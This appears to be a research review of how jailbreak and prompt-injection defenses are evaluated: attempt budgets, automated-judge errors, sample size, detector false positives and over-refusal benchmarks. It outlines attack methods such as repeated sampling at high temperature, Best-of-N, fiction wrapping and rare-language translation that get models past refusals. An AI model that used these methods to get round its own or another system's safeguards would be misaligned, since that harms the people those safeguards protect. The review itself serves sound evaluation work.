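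Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Huang and colleagues generated eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 replies in all, and a scoring model chose the most harmful-looking one for the judge. For GCG, they optimized a prompt for 500 steps and judged one reply to the final version. As the calculation above shows, 392 tries can turn a 1% chance into near certainty, so the 89% and the 31% measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, by judging the replies to 392 of the prompts it produced during optimization.

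They then reran the experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly more. Over 49 replies, a small chance per reply can become a large chance of at least one success. Most of the settings' apparent effect therefore came from how successes were counted. On the smaller 7B model, the single-reply rate did rise noticeably with temperature, so the settings had some effect there.

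Because repeated tries raise the success rate, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should be compared with a plain request that also gets 50. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 forbidden questions from Chu and colleagues' study without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

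The 83% should be treated with some caution. The two studies used different judges, and many replies may be incoherent at a temperature as high as 2.0. The questions are also a weak test of harm. The model answered 31% of them when asked once, and some are innocent, such as one about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten questions on political activities and found that one clearly could not be answered without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine.

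Nguyen and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They sent 50 plainly harmful AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, all three judges put the success rate at 50% or higher, while an informal reading by one of the researchers put it at about 42%. The requests weren't disguised, so repeating them seems to have been enough to get past the model's refusals on roughly two in five.

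The tests in many defense papers can't detect this weakness. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reports that most robustness tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Repeating a prompt then produces the same answer, while a real chatbot's answers vary.

### Attempt budgets can reverse a ranking

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 jailbreaks under equal budgets, counting each reply from the target model as one call. On Llama 3.1 8B and 200 HarmBench requests, the leader depended on where they stopped:

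| Attack | How it works | 5 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | A second model revises the prompt after each failure | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Best-of-N | Makes random small changes to the text and tries again | 43.5% | 96.0% |

The gap at 100 calls is only nine requests, so chance may account for some of it. An automated judge also decided when each attack had succeeded, so an attack that made more attempts gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. But the gap at five calls is large, and a developer who tested a defense with only five calls of Best-of-N would have used a much weaker attack than TAP.

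Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger reversal on Vicuna 7B. In their first test, DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, got one reply per request and succeeded 32% of the time. A rewriting attack allowed up to 25 replies succeeded 64% of the time. When both were limited to five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate starting points to one, so the number of replies wasn't the only change.

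Counting only calls to the target can understate the effort an attack takes. ReNeLLM, the most successful automated attack in He and colleagues' study, needed an average of only 3.9 target calls, but it made many more calls to the helper model that wrote its prompts. He and colleagues count the two separately because the target's provider can see calls to its own model and close the attacker's account, while calls to a helper running elsewhere take only time and money. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead proposes publishing a single score alongside the ordinary rate, giving less credit to successes that took more calls.

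Testing several versions of an attack also adds attempts, even if each version gets only one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 combinations of settings on 100 HarmBench requests:

| Model | Best combination | Average combination | Requests on which any combination succeeded |
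|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Papers usually report only a figure like the one in the first column. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three, plus the gap between the best and the average as a fraction of the best, which is 0.80 for Mistral. The average is the least useful of these figures because it depends on which combinations the researchers happened to include. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 combinations never worked, and a competent attacker would soon drop them.

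The last column matters more for a defense because an attacker can try one combination after another. But it reflects 36 attempts per request, compared with one in the first column, so repetition again explains part of the gap. Maple and colleagues did not include a control that ran the best combination 36 times, which would have shown how much the variety of combinations contributed.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

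So far, K has done most of the work. The judge can distort the result just as badly. Let α be the true success rate, the share of replies that really meet the definition of success. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and the judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. This FPR is a property of the judge and has nothing to do with how often a defense blocks harmless inputs. For one attempt per goal, and a judge whose error rates are the same throughout the test, Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula:

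expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 5% of attacks get past a defense, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks but also labels 10% of failed attacks as successes. The expected measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14, or 14%. This is almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. With this judge, a defense that blocked every attack would still have an expected measured rate of 10%.

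The same judge distorts the measured rate only slightly when most attacks succeed. If the true rate without the defense is 60%, the expected measurement is 58%. Someone comparing the two measurements would conclude that the defense cut attack success from 58% to 14%, when the true drop was from 60% to 5%.

A judge that is accurate overall can still bias a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers defeat half the time, and a judge that correctly grades about 80% of each system's replies. If the judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false positives on the second, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a 24% success rate against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while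 a judge based on a GPT model gave 64% and 36%.

False positives do much more damage when attempts are repeated, because one is enough for a goal to count as achieved. If a judge mislabels 1% of failed replies as successes, independently each time, about 39.5% of goals with 50 failed attempts will have at least one false success (1 − 0.99^50). A real judge's mistakes are probably less independent, since similar replies tend to get similar verdicts. Still, a judge that looks excellent on single replies may be useless for a test that allows many attempts.

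### Several judges, one set of attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and judged the replies in three ways. The first method counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences. In the third, the model Qwen3-30B follows StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. A refusal gets zero, and any other reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. Scores above 0.5 count as successes. Each percentage below covers 150 combinations of request and model, except in the last row, which averages all eight attacks.

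| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack puts the request into Zulu, Hmong, Guarani or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. It ranks first of the eight attacks under two procedures and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request. Such a reply neither refuses the request nor helps with it, so the 96.0% success rate is almost useless as a measure of harm.

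The third procedure is stricter about translation, but on DeepInception and persuasive rewording it finds far more successes than the classifier does. Nobody has checked its verdicts in this experiment against independent human labels, and Qwen3-30B also helped to write or select prompts for two of the attacks. So although the 2.7% is more believable than the 96.0%, it can't be taken as the true success rate.

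Human labels allow a more direct check. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies that three people had each labeled for HarmBench. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models prompted to grade the replies. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and recall is another name for its true positive rate. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows the attack success rate each judge would report for the same replies.

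| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | — | — | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So a researcher could report 53% or 3% for the same replies. The low recall may be partly due to the wording of the grading instructions, which Gao did not tune, and larger models would probably do better. But small judges like these are cheap and convenient, so a researcher might well use one without checking it.

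Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 0.53 × 0.835, or about 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. The correction doesn't account for missed successes, so it can't correct the rates from the last two judges. It also goes wrong when the precision comes from a different test. The classifier's false positive rate on these replies is about 16%. If it had the same error rates on a well-defended model with a true success rate of 5%, it would report about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower this only to 17%. Its precision in the new test would be about 24%, because real successes would be rare but false positives would still be common.

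### What the coin-flip result covers

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that four automated judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. They attacked four open models in five ways, using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated the replies from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. They tested the judges on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing gives 50%. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

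The team first ran a fifth judge, a version of StrongREJECT, and gave human labelers only the replies it classified as harmful. They did this because most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labeling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But it means the test contains none of the easy cases that judges get right. The same HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 90% of Gao's replies, which come from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate it, and 83% of the 100 JailbreakBench examples that *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used as its test.

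"Coin flip" therefore fairly describes how these judges perform on replies that another judge has already labeled harmful, rightly or wrongly, but not how they perform on replies in general. Those are the relevant replies for checking whether a reported success is real. Because the study includes only these replies, it can't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed.

The paper gives its total number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second figure is the sum of the 2,370 labels by the team and the 4,272 by outside labelers. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. These percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also states that replies became rarer at each higher level of harm. If so, people agreed with the first judge about only 22% of the replies it had flagged. The labelers counted a reply as harmful if the model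 tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so their standard for harm was not especially strict.

Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and its success rate fell the most under this check. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks shown, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction is probably too severe for an attack with many flagged replies to the same request. Each reply may be a false positive, but the attacker needs only one real success, which becomes more likely as flagged replies accumulate, according to the paper's own analysis.

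Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that for some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

### Errors that flatter a defense

False positives inflate an attack's success rate and make a defense look worse than it is. Missed successes lower the rate and make the defense look better, and a defense can cause them by changing how the model writes. For example, if a researcher counts every reply without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, a defense that only makes the model apologize before giving the same harmful answer would cut the measured rate to zero.

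Trained judges have subtler versions of this weakness. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 replies, 50 of them harmful, in other styles while keeping their meaning. A person who labeled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. This is a difference of only 12 replies, so its exact size is uncertain. WildGuard, another judge, went from missing 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer than before. A defense that made a model answer in a more literary style could therefore appear to help under one judge and make no difference under another.

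*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against 600 human-labeled examples and found a strong bias in the same direction. The judge had 2.3% false positives but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The paper calls a jailbreak "universal" if its success rate in a field, such as chemical weapons, is above 75%. If this threshold applies to the judge's uncorrected verdicts, and the judge's error rates are the same in every field, a jailbreak that really works 90% of the time would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. It would need a true rate of about 98% to reach 75% on average. Finding no universal jailbreaks for a model is then weaker evidence of safety than the 75% threshold suggests, while the ones the paper did find are very likely real.

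Judge errors can also make some defenses look weaker than they are. Circuit Breakers makes a model produce garbled text when it starts to say something harmful, and Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges mistake replies from such models for successful attacks more often than replies from ordinary models. Evaluators have to check the direction of the error for each defense, because a judge that works well on the undefended model may not have been trained or tested on the kind of text the defended model produces.

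### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate measured on a few dozen goals can differ substantially from the true rate by chance. Suppose an attack fails on all 50 goals in a test. If its true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^50. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. The result therefore rules out a true rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish 0% from 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of goals, so a claim of "below 1%" requires about 300 goals with no successes.

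The calculation treats the goals as independent draws from the kind of request the claim covers. We learn less from ten goals about bombs than from ten goals on different topics. If the claim is about new questions, asking 50 questions 100 times each also doesn't amount to 5,000 independent trials.

An attack success rate is most uncertain near 50%. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Few papers report any interval. Common test sets have between 100 and 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only part of one to save computing time. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests.

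A narrow interval can still be in the wrong place. In the earlier example with a true rate of 5% and a measured rate of 14%, testing more goals would shrink the interval around 14%. Beyer and colleagues found a real case of this in an OpenAI study that compared its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They read the results off a chart. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 274 requests and Claude to about 247, a difference that chance would produce only about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the two models at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by much more than it had underestimated o1's. (The calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models got the same requests. A test that paired the answers might be more sensitive.)

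Small samples are enough to detect large effects, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. If a static attack succeeds on none of 50 goals and an adaptive attack succeeds on 48, the test is large enough to show that the defense has failed. Small samples are a problem when a paper ranks two defenses with rates of 6% and 10% on 100 requests, because chance could easily produce that difference.

### Noise from the attack itself

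The definition of the attack success rate also assumes that the attack works as intended. Beyer and colleagues show how easily an implementation mistake can weaken an attack. Llama 2 starts each reply with an invisible space token, and a version of GCG that leaves this token out optimizes toward an opening that the model would never naturally produce. When the prompts from all 250 steps were judged, the correct version succeeded on 91% of 100 HarmBench requests and the faulty one on 63%. The mistake doesn't show in the visible text, so a researcher who made it while testing a new defense could easily credit the defense with the lower success rate.

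Reasonable choices about how to run an attack also change its success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the standard chat format, different rules for which tokens the attack could use, and different numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, lowered it to 47%.

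Another problem arises with GCG and several similar attacks, which search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is". A model that normally starts its replies in another way is harder to push toward this phrase and looks more robust than it is. Some defenses make this worse, since their developers trained the model on examples that begin the same way. Beyer and colleagues found that such an opening was extremely improbable for many of the safety-trained versions they tested, including Circuit Breakers, even in reply to a harmless request about writing a blog post. When GCG fails against such a model, it may have failed only to produce those words, and an attack that aims for a different opening could still succeed.

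The choice of judge also affects the success rate. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT's on more than five million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. The gap between the two judges' success rates varied widely, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Because the gap varies, one can't convert between papers that used different judges by adding a constant.

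Beyer and colleagues also consider reasons not to worry about these problems. Research on image generation advanced quickly with measures widely known to be flawed, and judges of harmful text are getting better as definitions of success become more precise. This gives some reason for optimism about the long-run direction of research, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to trust a particular defense now.

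### When code can check the outcome

When the target is an agent, a program can replace the judge by checking what the agent did, as in AgentDojo, so an apologetic tone or a literary style can't affect the result.

Model judges seem to make fewer mistakes with prompt injections than with jailbreaks, but they still make some. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people reviewed the full records of a sample of agent runs, half of which a judge had labeled successes and half failures. The judge used to build the test cases agreed with them 94% of the time, and the one used for the final results 98%. In every disagreement, the judge reported a success although the agent had not done what the attacker wanted, an error that makes a defense look worse than it is. A typical example would be counting an agent as hijacked when it only read or repeated the malicious text, which the reviewers explicitly ruled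 out. They found no missed successes, though their sample can't show that there were none.

A program can reliably check whether an attack succeeded only if the attacker's goal is a definite event that the system records, such as a sent email, a deleted file or a changed password. An attack that slightly biases a summary toward one product leaves no such record. Most jailbreaks are also hard to check this way, because the harm lies in what the answer says.

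The check also has to match the attacker's goal. A program that looks for a secret key in the agent's output will miss a key spelled backward. One that looks for any payment to a certain account may count a payment the user asked for. An agent that tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong will count as having resisted, although the defense did nothing. Jia and colleagues' results for StruQ and SecAlign had the same problem.

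## False positives and lost usefulness

A low attack success rate is of little use if the defense achieves it by blocking harmless inputs or making the model much worse at ordinary work. Both effects can be large, and the usual measurements can fail to reveal them.

### How to count a detector's errors

A detector can be right or wrong about an attack, and right or wrong about a harmless input. True positives (TP) are attacks that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless inputs that it lets through. Three common measures follow from these counts:

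- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of attacks that it misses. The detection rate, or recall, is 1 − FNR.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks.

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. The area under the curve (AUC), which Fomin used to compare classifiers, measures only how often the detector scores an attack higher than a harmless input, so it covers all thresholds at once.

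A detector can therefore have a perfect AUC and still catch no attacks. Suppose every attack scores 0.3 and every harmless input scores 0.1. The AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misses every attack. A threshold of 0.2 would catch every attack without flagging any harmless input, but the AUC doesn't help the developer find it.

Jia and colleagues found both kinds of threshold failure when they tested two detectors on the standard handwritten attack:

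| Detector | Test set | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

On OpenPromptInjection, PromptGuard ranked most attacks above most harmless inputs, but its threshold was so low that it flagged 89% of the harmless ones. On MMLU-PI, the harder set, Attention Tracker ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly but still missed 69% of the attacks. Attention Tracker raised no false alarms on either set, but it blocked most ordinary work in Geng and colleagues' study. The two studies may have used different thresholds or underlying models. No one could have predicted either result from Attention Tracker's AUC alone.

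A detector with a high AUC can also fail completely at the thresholds that matter. For example, a detector might give its highest scores to 1% of harmless inputs, rank every attack just below them, and rank the other 99% of harmless inputs at the bottom. Its AUC would be 0.99, but it would catch no attacks at any false positive rate below 1%.

An attack that evades a detector can still fail, because the model may ignore the planted instruction. Jia and colleagues checked whether this happened when they optimized attacks against the detector Attention Tracker. Its false negative rate rose to 0.96 on OpenPromptInjection and 1.00 on MMLU-PI, and every text that evaded it also made the model do the attacker's task.

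### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company screens a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If checking an alarm takes a minute, checking them all takes about 168 hours.

In general, if a share π of all inputs are attacks,

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + FPR × (1 − π))

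The same detector has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the inputs are attacks, but 0.98% on the company's traffic. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, can also mislead. This detector is 99% accurate on the company's traffic, while a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

For half of the company's alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is no higher than that, a developer would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless inputs, even if it raised no false alarms.

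Developers often add a second, slower check for the inputs that the first one flags. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 98 of the 99 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. Two detectors usually make some of the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

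The value of a second check therefore depends on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs that reaches it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined 19 layered defenses and found that none of their developers reported this mix. They also studied BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group, on 25,000 prompts. A harmless verdict from its last classifier could release only 152 of them, all attacks, so improving that classifier could not have corrected any false alarms.

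### False alarms inside agents

An agent may read dozens of emails, search results and database records during one task. If it reads 50 harmless items and the detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each, the chance that at least one false alarm interrupts the task is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a false positive rate of about 0.2% per item.

Zhuowen Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* measured how often 15 detectors would interrupt real benchmark tasks. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without a language model. There was no attack, so the 339 tool results had to be harmless. Another 1,533 came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows five of the detectors at their default thresholds. "Ordinary text" means software documentation, business emails and educational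 web pages. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its tool results.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| PromptGuard, 2024 version | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger model | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
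| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated. The share of stopped tasks probably overstates the damage a little, since an agent that loses a confirmation message can sometimes carry on. The newer detectors in the last two rows avoid the problem almost entirely, so screening tool results doesn't have to cause it.

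The 39.5% above is a rough figure because false alarms tend to cluster. AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 tool results on average. If each task had exactly that many and PIGuard's false alarms were independent, PIGuard would have stopped about 71% of the tasks instead of 59.8%.

Testing a detector on ordinary text is a poor substitute for testing it on tool results. Protect AI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Results on one agent benchmark better predicted results on the other, with a correlation of 0.67 (Kendall's τ) between the detectors' rankings by false positive rate. A company can also measure false positives on its own agent's tool results, which requires no attacks.

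### An audit in which the false positive rate is 11.70% or 1.51%

Some systems have a third option besides allowing an input and blocking it, which is to ask a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *CASCADE*, audited one such system, which they had built themselves. CASCADE protects applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. It combines pattern-matching rules with a comparison between each input and a set of reference texts, and it can also ask a local Llama 3 model to review uncertain cases. The test set had 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless inputs. Without the Llama reviewer, the system handled them as follows:

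| Decision | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 |
| Referred to a person | 3,269 | 155 |
| Blocked | 28 | 23 |

If referrals count as positives, the detection rate is 94.77% and the false positive rate is 11.70% (178 of 1,521). If only blocked inputs count, the detection rate is 0.80% and the false positive rate is 1.51%. Combining the 94.77% from the first count with the 1.51% from the second would make the detector look much better than it is under either count.

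The system sent 68.5% of all inputs to a person for review, which neither false positive rate shows. The share is this high partly because 70% of the test inputs were attacks. The system sent 10.2% of harmless inputs to review, and that figure would be a better guide to the workload in traffic with few attacks, but it still means about 100,000 reviews per million inputs.

Adding the Llama reviewer changed 1,492 decisions from "referred" to "blocked". Referrals fell to 38.6% of inputs, while the share of harmless inputs that the system blocked outright rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. When referrals count as positives, this change did not affect either error rate, because the newly blocked inputs had already counted as positives when they were referred. The reviewer also judged 90 inputs harmless, but a rule elsewhere in the system kept them all in the queue. Of these, 57 were harmless and 33 were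 attacks.

#### Wrappers that reveal the answer

A more basic problem with the test set is that its formatting often reveals which records are attacks. About two thirds of the records are texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call. Four wrappers appear only around attacks, and the fifth appears only around harmless text. The attack wrappers also contain suspicious phrases of their own. A rule that looks only for those four wrappers catches 72.84% of the attacks with no false positives. CASCADE's 93-pattern rule engine, tested separately, caught 61.05% with a false positive rate of 6.05%.

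Many texts appear both with and without a wrapper, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure the wrapper's effect. The system flagged 21.15% of harmless texts on their own, but only 3.21% of the same texts in the harmless wrapper. It caught 86.00% of attacks on their own and 97.99% in an attack wrapper. On distinct texts without wrappers, the detection rate was 85.84% and the false positive rate was 21.13%. These two rates are probably the best estimates of how the system would perform on new text, but they are still optimistic because its developers used the same data to build it.

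The labels weren't perfect either. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen false positives that the rule engine had not flagged. One was an explicit request for software to take over a vehicle's controls, so its benign label was wrong. A sample of eight is too small to estimate how common such errors are.

#### A description that didn't match the software

The records of individual decisions also showed that the published description did not identify the system that had run. The researchers tested one rule engine alone, but the full system used a different one, which flagged 52.66% of harmless inputs before later stages cleared most of them. The documented blocking rule blocked only 24 inputs, all among the first 48 of the run, when the system was still warming up and using different thresholds.

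All 23 harmless inputs that the system blocked were stopped by a filter designed to check the model's answers for leaked credentials. The 1.51% false positive rate therefore reflects the misuse of this filter, not errors by the detector. The test had no answers, so the software gave the filter the first 100 characters of each input instead, and it reacted to words such as "password". One of the blocked inputs was a question about resetting a forgotten password.

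Even the review threshold was unclear. The released code contained four candidate values, and the deployment files selected 0.42. But the software moves some scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and 158 records scored 0.31 and 88 scored 0.34, which both point to a threshold of 0.36. Outsiders could have worked this out only because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published the score of every record.

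#### Corrections between versions

The first preprint presented the rule engine's results as those of the complete system. A later version corrected this and withdrew the claim that CASCADE was better than published alternatives, since the researchers had never run any alternative on their data. It also withdrew a criticism of competitors' false positive rates. The criticism relied on a paper by Jamshidi and colleagues that listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as false positive rates, when they were the shares of harmless tool calls that the defense had let through. A further revision reported the discovery that there were two different rule engines.

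Such a history might make CASCADE look unusually careless, but few developers have examined their own systems this closely. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also looked up the false positive rates of six comparable defenses. The three with usable figures were:

- MCPShield rejected between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the language model it used.
- MindGuard had a false positive rate of 0.9% at a strict threshold and 38.9% at a permissive one.
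- The defense by Jamshidi and colleagues wrongly blocked 3% to 10% of harmless tool calls, depending on the model. With every protection switched on, the rate was 21.6%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

### Harmless inputs that look suspicious

A detector can learn to react to words that often occur in attacks, so harmless text without those words may be too easy a test. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call the resulting false positives over-defense. In their example, Protect AI's detector flags a programmer's question about whether they can ignore a warning in their code, apparently because of the word "ignore".

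Li and Liu built a test set, NotInject, to measure over-defense. They looked for words that are much more common in known attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences using these trigger words. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two, and a third contain three. The researchers checked every sentence by hand. The table also shows results on other harmless prompts and on attacks from two other benchmarks.

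| Detector | NotInject flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, 2024 version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o as a detector | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3, which is designed to detect harmful content rather than injections specifically, had the best NotInject score but missed 72% of the attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would score even better on NotInject, so the NotInject scores in the first column mean little without the attack detection rates in the last.

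To reduce over-defense in their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu tested an early version on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector with them. This cut the share of NotInject prompts it flagged from 35.7% to 12.7% without reducing the share of attacks it caught.

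InjecGuard's training data did not include NotInject, but the same model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences, apparently from the same instructions. This probably made the test easier for InjecGuard than for its competitors. Zhuowen Liu later found that InjecGuard and PIGuard give identical scores, so InjecGuard is the detector that flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. Training on sentences with trigger words did not stop it from flagging harmless short confirmation messages.

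Newer guardrails do better on NotInject, although many look for harmful requests and so are less likely to react to its trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.54%, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none.

ShieldGemma may still often block harmless text despite its perfect score on NotInject. A guardrail's false positives depend on what it looks for, and NotInject covers only words typical of injections. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates, whether they were checking prompts, a model's reasoning or its final answers.

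Two other test sets cover needless refusals, where a model or filter mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to "kill" a computer process, along with harmful prompts for contrast. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guardrail, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

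OR-Bench is another set of prompts for testing over-refusal. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) used 1,000 of them to compare three guardrails. Llama Guard rejected 22, GradSafe rejected 2 and JBShield rejected none, but Llama Guard also stopped more attacks. Hong and colleagues found that GradSafe lowered attack success by only 1.3 percentage points on average, which makes its low rejection rate less impressive.

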